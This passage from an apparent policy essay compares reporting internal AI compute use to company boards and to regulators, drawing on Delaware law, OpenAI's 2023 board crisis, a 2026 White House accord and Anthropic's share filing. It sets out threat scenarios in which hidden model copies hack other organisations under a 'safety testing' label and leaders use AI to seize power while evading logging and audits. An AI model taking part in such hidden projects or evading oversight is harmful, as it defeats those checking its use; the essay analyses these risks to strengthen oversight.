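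Published shares of compute reveal much less than the log, though a competitor might still guess from a sudden jump in research compute that a large training run had begun. ARI would avoid this by publishing only summaries about safety, evaluation and oversight, along with the government's own aggregated reports. But the public would then have to trust officials to read the rest and act on it.

Customers also have confidential information, so Dean and Larsen's proposed log would omit the text of conversations that a company has agreed not to retain. An auditor would then have to judge from token counts and account details whether those conversations really came from customers.

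Cost is a weaker objection. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the evaluation group METR used $400,000 worth of tokens in its outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. That is a lot for a non-profit group, but it is about four minutes of OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026. OpenAI paid for the tokens, which is a more serious problem because an investigator who depends on a company's money may hesitate to embarrass it. ARI would send developers' fees for private verifiers through a fund run by the regulator and cap the share of a verifier's income from any one developer. Government examiners would do the work until enough good verifiers exist.

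The argument over categories is harder to settle. Dean and Larsen would count a job as capabilities work if it makes models more capable at all, even if it also makes them safer. They admit they have no crisp definition and that there are many edge cases. Suppose 100 research chip-hours include 3 that help only with safety, 3 that help mainly with safety but also improve the model a little, 4 that help equally with both, and 90 that are purely capabilities work. Dean and Larsen would put the safety share at 3%. Anthropic's rule, as Soni describes it, would probably give 6%. A company that counted everything with some safety benefit could claim 10%.

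A regulator could choose one of these rules and apply it to every company. Until then, it makes more sense to compare a company's reports with its own earlier ones than with its competitors' reports, as long as the company does not change its rules in between.

Lifland, Dean and Larsen also have doubts about their own proposal. Lifland describes his confidence in the arguments for it as medium. Dean and Larsen say they published quickly because of the urgency and are not very confident in any particular detail. They also think their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would then have strong reasons to cheat, and they recommend stricter auditing in that case. This is a serious problem for any law that limits how much compute a company may use for AI research, but it matters less for a law that only requires companies to report the figures, since they would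 gain less by falsifying them.

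## Reporting to regulators compared with reporting to boards

An audited compute report is useful only if its recipients can understand it and act on it. Researchers who design reporting schemes usually intend the reports for governments. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers report to officials, other developers and independent experts, and does not list company boards among the recipients. In September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies agreed instead that safety reports would go to a committee of each company's own directors.

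### What directors can demand

Anthropic and OpenAI are Delaware corporations, so Delaware law largely determines their directors' rights and duties. Each director can inspect the company's books and records for a purpose reasonably related to the role, and can ask the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, to enforce this right. Because the right belongs to each director individually, a majority of the board normally can't vote to deny one director access. If the company kept the kind of job log that Dean and Larsen propose, a director could ask for every entry on an unreleased model, including who owned each job, whereas the EU's AI Office must ask only for what it strictly needs.

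The right covers only records that exist, so it does not oblige a company to log its computing jobs. If a log does exist, a director has to know enough to ask for it. Most directors are part-time and rely on the papers managers prepare for them.

### The duty to monitor

Directors must also watch for serious risks. The Court of Chancery described this duty in 1996 in a case about Caremark, a health care company accused of paying doctors for referrals, and lawyers still call such lawsuits Caremark claims. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors can be liable if they:

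- utterly failed to set up any system for reporting risks to the board; or
- set one up and then consciously failed to monitor it.

Shareholders have to prove bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were neglecting their duty. A board that tried and did a poor job is usually not liable. The 1996 opinion called this kind of claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win, and courts dismiss most of these suits early.

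In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a suit to proceed against directors of Blue Bell Creameries, whose ice cream had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Managers had received reports of contamination, but the board had no committee on food safety and no regular process for hearing about it. Boeing's directors faced a similar claim after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. They settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid.

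Misuse of an unreleased model is plausibly as central a risk for an AI developer as listeria is for an ice cream maker, so a board that never hears about internal use is taking a legal risk. But the law requires little of the reporting system itself, and a quarterly slide stating that internal use was safe might be enough to defeat a claim against the directors. Directors may also rely in good faith on what officers tell them, so a chief executive who lies to the board may protect its members from liability.

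Courts are more willing to find bad faith when directors ignored the law than when they misjudged a business risk. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow a published framework that covers internal use, so it probably strengthens directors' duty under Delaware law. Directors who knew their company was ignoring the framework would be tolerating a violation of state law.

The threat of lawsuits can also make companies cautious about what they put in writing. Since 2025, a shareholder investigating a possible suit can usually get minutes and the papers directors received for their decisions, but not much else, so a company has a reason to put little in those papers. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, identifies the same problem with logs of AI use, which a company might have to hand over as evidence.

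### OpenAI's board in November 2023

On November 17, 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The board ran the nonprofit that controlled the business, and its duty was to the nonprofit's mission, not to investors, so on paper few boards have had more freedom to act against a chief executive.

The directors seem to have been poorly informed. Helen Toner, one of the four, said in 2024 that they had learned about ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The journalist Keach Hagey reported in 2025 that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India before its release without approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. OpenAI's independent directors reportedly found out when an employee stopped one of them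 in a hallway.

Toner was a party to the dispute, so her account is not neutral. WilmerHale, a law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI, concluded in March 2024 that the removal followed a breakdown in trust and did not arise from concerns about product safety. OpenAI published only a summary of the review. Still, a report on internal use should cover events like the GPT-4 test. The directors had a right to inspect records, but it did not help them because they did not know there was anything to look for.

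OpenAI's board acted quickly in removing Altman, but he returned within five days, after more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. This is only limited evidence against reporting to boards, because removing a popular chief executive is much harder than ordering a team to shut down one computing job. The directors had also told employees very little about their reasons, and might have kept more support if they could have cited an auditor's finding about a specific use of a model.

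### How the two recipients compare

Kolt and colleagues list four qualities a government recipient needs: good information security, technical competence, the resources and legal authority to respond, and independence. Boards need the same qualities. Speed and access to detail also matter when the reports cover internal AI work.

| | Boards | Agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Access to detail | Directors can inspect company records, but OpenAI's apparently missed the launch of ChatGPT | The AI Office can demand documents; California's Office of Emergency Services (OES) gets a summary |
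| Technical skill | OpenAI's 2023 board included its chief scientist | CAISI, the US testing centre, runs its own tests on frontier models |
| Speed | OpenAI's directors could remove Altman without anyone's permission | In November, the European Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been |
| Power to act | A board can stop a job or dismiss the chief executive | The Commission can fine a company 3% of its turnover; OES cannot fine anyone |
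| Confidentiality | Few people see board papers, and directors owe the company secrecy | BIS proposed to receive descriptions of unreleased models by email |
| Independence | Three of the four directors who removed Altman left the board when he returned | President Trump ended the federal reporting duty on his first day in office |

Agencies such as the AI Office and OES differ from each other as much as they differ from boards. Kolt and colleagues call the combination of qualities they want a new "muscle" that governments will have to develop. ARI proposes standing teams of examiners, modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks. It expects the volume of work to strain these teams more than any lack of expertise.

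A quarterly report may be too slow for either recipient. Davidson and colleagues cite Davidson's speculative estimate of a 40% chance that software improvements alone would produce three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research. If that is even roughly right, a board that meets every three months might not learn about a much more capable model until someone had been using it for weeks. A board committee could avoid this delay by keeping permanent access to the job log. An agency could do the same by stationing examiners at the company, though the company would have to trust them with its experiments.

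### A staff member

The secret project described earlier runs 1,000 copies of a model on 1,000 of a company's 400,000 chips. Suppose the company has not released the model, the copies are breaking into other organisations' computers, and whoever runs the copies labels the work as safety testing.

If the culprit is a staff member, neither the board nor the regulator is likely to notice such a small project in a report on compute shares. The board has a better chance of finding it by other means, because the company's leaders want to catch this person and already employ people who can. Directors could ask the security team to sample jobs and question their owners. A regulator would have to rely on the same team and would hear from it later.

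Davidson and colleagues point out that a single session may look harmless, since looking for a software vulnerability is also the first step in fixing it. They want companies to log activity and review patterns over many sessions, along with each user's role and duties. A reviewer could then ask why someone assigned to test one model for a week had been running a thousand copies for two months.

A regulator could still help by requiring the log and the review. Otherwise, a board that had never heard of a case like this might not think to pay for either.

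### A chief executive with a compliant board

The chief executive might be the one running the project. Davidson and colleagues think leaders of AI companies, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to use AI to seize power. Their paper concerns future systems that surpass top human experts at skills such as strategy and hacking, and makes no claim about how many leaders would try. In its fairly mundane account of how a chief executive might get private access, the executive could demand unrestricted, unmonitored use on the grounds that it would improve productivity or reduce legal liability, and employees would find it hard to refuse.

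Reporting to the board fails in this case because the people who write the board's papers work for the chief executive, and the directors don't want to look further. Under Delaware law, the directors would be fairly safe from liability as long as a reporting system existed and they had not knowingly ignored a warning. One stubborn director could make a difference by demanding the records, which doesn't require the other directors' support.

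How compliant a board is depends partly on who chooses it. Anthropic's seven founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on general matters after its share offering, according to *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026). But the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees own no part of the company, will choose a majority of the board, which should make the board more independent than one chosen by the founders. Mowshowitz (2026) is less reassured in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. He reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust, and he regards the trust as a body for good governance, not AI safety.

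A regulator has a better chance than a board of finding the project, provided it does not rely on the chief executive's account. If the executive exempted the project from logging, the company could file a report that matched its log but omitted the project. An outside chip count would probably miss 1,000 chips too, because ordinary downtime would hide them. The discrepancy would be easier to find if the project grew to 20,000 chips, or 5% of the total.

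The regulator's best source would be an employee. ARI's plan protects whistleblowers and lets their reports prompt a special examination, and staff could also approach examiners they knew from regular visits to the company. This source could disappear as AI takes over running and developing models. Davidson and colleagues warn that a leader could eventually direct a large AI workforce without involving other people, leaving nobody to report it. They suggest configuring AI systems to alert independent outsiders when someone asks for help with a coup. Because a chief executive might try to remove that safeguard first, they also want security measures that even the most senior insiders cannot bypass.

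### An executive working with officials

The hardest case is when the executive has partners in government, such as officials who want to use the model against political opponents and can influence the agency that receives the company's reports.

Reporting to that agency now fails, as reporting to the board did before, because the recipient is on the culprit's side. Officials could tell the agency not to ask questions or could take over the case on national security grounds. Confidentiality rules that protect companies' secrets would also stop anyone else from seeing that the reports were incomplete. Under section 705 of the Defense Production Act, an honest civil servant who leaked a company's confidential answers could go to prison.

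Honest directors might not be able to help if officials classified the project. They would need security clearances to learn about it, and US industrial security rules allow companies to exclude directors without clearances. The executive could truthfully tell the board that the law prevented any further explanation.

There is no public evidence that anyone is doing this. But officials and AI companies already have dealings that outsiders cannot examine. ARI says the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models based on unspecified criteria. An agency with that much informal power over a company could use it to improve safety or to extract favours, and outsiders might not be able to tell which from the public record.

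Davidson and colleagues would spread the information more widely. They want companies to tell several trusted groups who is using AI systems, for what, and with how much compute, and to publish a redacted version. The groups include:

- a significant number of the company's employees;
- officials in the executive branch;
- members of the legislature from all major parties;
- independent auditors and other expert bodies.

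Opposition legislators are the most useful addition in this case, because they have a reason to object and a public platform. They would still need someone to explain the reports, which is why the paper recommends that auditors check that the information is accurate and any redactions are appropriate. A state office or the European Commission would also be outside a president's direct control, although neither could easily obtain American classified information.

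ARI's plan includes a different protection against officials who abuse their power. An emergency order to stop a company's internal use of a model would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, which would put the evidence before a judge. This restrains officials who want to stop a project, but not those who want a secret project to continue.

### The White House accord

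President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026, with leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. It is a single page, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as voluntary. According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, which quotes the text at length, each company agreed to:

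1. monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that they do not hack or access systems in unintended ways;
2. empower an internal team to check that these controls work;
3. have an independent external auditor or evaluator check them too;
4. designate an independent committee of directors to oversee this work, receive reports from the teams and the auditors, and ensure that the company fixes any problems.

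The committee is in a better position than OpenAI's directors were in 2023. If auditors report to it directly, a chief executive has less control over what the board learns. The accord may also make a Caremark claim easier to bring, because a committee that received an auditor's warning and did nothing would have trouble arguing that it had not known about the problem.

The accord has two weaknesses as a way to report internal workloads. First, its controls are meant to ensure that models behave as intended, and a model that obeys the chief executive's secret orders may meet that standard. An auditor could therefore find no fault with the controls without asking who was using the model or why. Second, the four commitments do not mention compute, so a committee would have to request compute figures itself.

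It also leaves the company in charge of the checking. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, although the companies agreed to meet and develop standards. A chief executive with a compliant board could choose an undemanding auditor, who would then report to that board. The text acknowledges that it may make sense to turn these steps into law as the technology evolves. A law could fix much of this problem by requiring the auditor's report to go to a regulator at the same time as the committee.

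### Several recipients at once

Sending everything to everyone would spread secrets unnecessarily. Kolt and colleagues propose "differential disclosure", in which different recipients get different information. Only governments would learn about planned training runs, compute, and statistics on how companies use their models. Governments, other developers, and independent experts would all receive test results, reports of incidents and near misses, and descriptions of safeguards. A developer would receive reports only if it contributed its own.

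Under this scheme, the 1,000 secret copies would appear in statistics that only officials could see, which would not help if those officials were involved. But if an insider leaked the model's weights and the company discovered it, experts and participating developers would also receive a report. Adding the board committee and a few legislators to the list for usage statistics would be fairly easy, and they would not need the technical details of each experiment.

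Kolt and colleagues also warn that a duty to disclose test results could discourage companies from testing rigorously. They suggest legal protection for companies that report, together with penalties for deliberate or negligent misreporting. In a voluntary scheme, companies could pay a bond and get the money back gradually if they participate in good faith.

Reporting to both a board and a regulator provides a useful check only if the two can compare the reports. Suppose a company tells its board that research agents use 20% of its compute and tells the regulator 12%. The difference might come from an honest disagreement over categories, but someone should have to explain it. A law could require the company to give both the same figures and have a named officer sign them. ARI already wants each developer to name an officer responsible for its safety framework.

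### Anthropic's share-offering filing

A company that sells shares to the public already has to give the same document, the registration statement, to its board, a regulator and investors. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy the shares can hold every director personally liable if the statement contained a material falsehood or omitted a material fact that it was required to include. They do not have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. A director's main defence is to show that he or she investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the statement was accurate. The burden of proof is reversed in a Caremark claim, where the shareholder has to prove bad faith.

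Anthropic filed its prospectus, known as an S-1, on October 26, 2026, and added third-quarter results on November 2. Besides the spending totals described earlier, it includes many details about where the company gets its compute. Tom's Hardware counts roughly $800 billion in deals with suppliers including Broadcom, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceXAI. The Broadcom leases alone will cost about $161 billion. Strauss and O'Reilly report that compute costs rose 77% from the second quarter to the third, and that Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term compute at prices well above those in its long-term contracts.

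A regulator may find the list of suppliers more useful than the totals, because it shows which companies to ask for delivery and billing records when making an independent chip count. Anthropic's public filing leaves out the total of its computing commitments, some of which run until 2045, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*.

Strauss and O'Reilly find more important omissions. The filing does not report:

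- how many tokens Anthropic's models processed for customers, or the revenue and cost per token;
- how much of the computing capacity it has contracted for has been delivered or is in use;
- how much it pays each of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, or earns through each of them.

Anthropic also had not yet filed its contracts to buy computing power from those companies. Strauss and O'Reilly compare this with the oil industry, where US rules require producers to use common definitions when reporting how much they extract, their average sale price and their average production cost. They want AI companies to report tokens in the same way.

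These omissions also matter for internal workloads, although Strauss and O'Reilly are mainly concerned with investors. If Anthropic reported how much capacity was in use and how many tokens it processed for customers, outsiders could estimate how much capacity went to everything else. They still would not know how much of that went to training and how much to agents working for staff. According to Tom's Hardware, the filing describes compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", which helps explain why the split depends so heavily on the company's own accounting choices.

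Directors' liability does not fill these gaps. It applies to what the company says and what the rules require it to say, and no securities rule specifically requires a breakdown of internal compute. Liability also requires that the information matter to a reasonable investor. At $2 per chip-hour, the 1,000-chip project costs about $17.5 million a year, or roughly 0.1% of what Anthropic was spending on compute in the first half of 2026. An investor has little financial reason to care about a project that size, even though it could do enormous harm to the public.

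The case for disclosing compute used for automated AI research is stronger. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic as telling investors that its core business plan involves AI improving itself, and that it will lose to rivals otherwise. If so, the share of compute used for this research plausibly matters to anyone valuing the company. The Securities and Exchange Commission can request additional information before an offering, so it could ask for that figure without a new AI law.

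### The case for each channel

The best argument for relying on boards is that they can see the most detail and act on it immediately. A company may also write more candidly for its own directors than for an agency that could fine it. Detailed reports to government also create a danger, because an official who knows exactly what a company is running knows where to apply pressure. This worry is more than theoretical, since the Pentagon claims to have threatened AI companies with export controls. A well-informed board might be enough to deal with a rogue staff member.

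Supporters of reporting to regulators can reply that a board is least able to check the most powerful person in the company. Directors must also consider the cost of stopping a project. Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, so their directors must weigh the public interest against profit, but only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue them for getting the balance wrong, not the members of the public who would suffer from a cyberattack. A regulator can also compare companies. If one developer's internal use doubled in a month while its competitors' stayed flat, an official with every company's reports could ask why, but each board would see only its own company's.

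Reporting to both regulators and boards costs more and creates more opportunities for leaks. Each recipient might also assume that the other is watching. But the two are unlikely to fail for the same reason unless executives and officials are working together, and someone misusing compute would have to deceive or control both. The extra cost is small for companies that spend billions of dollars on compute each quarter, particularly if both recipients get the same report.

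The board committee should receive urgent findings first, since it can stop a job the same day. The auditor should also send them directly to the regulator, so that neither the chief executive nor the committee can hold them back. Where officials may be involved, opposition legislators or an independent body also need enough information to notice that something is missing, even if they never see the full log.
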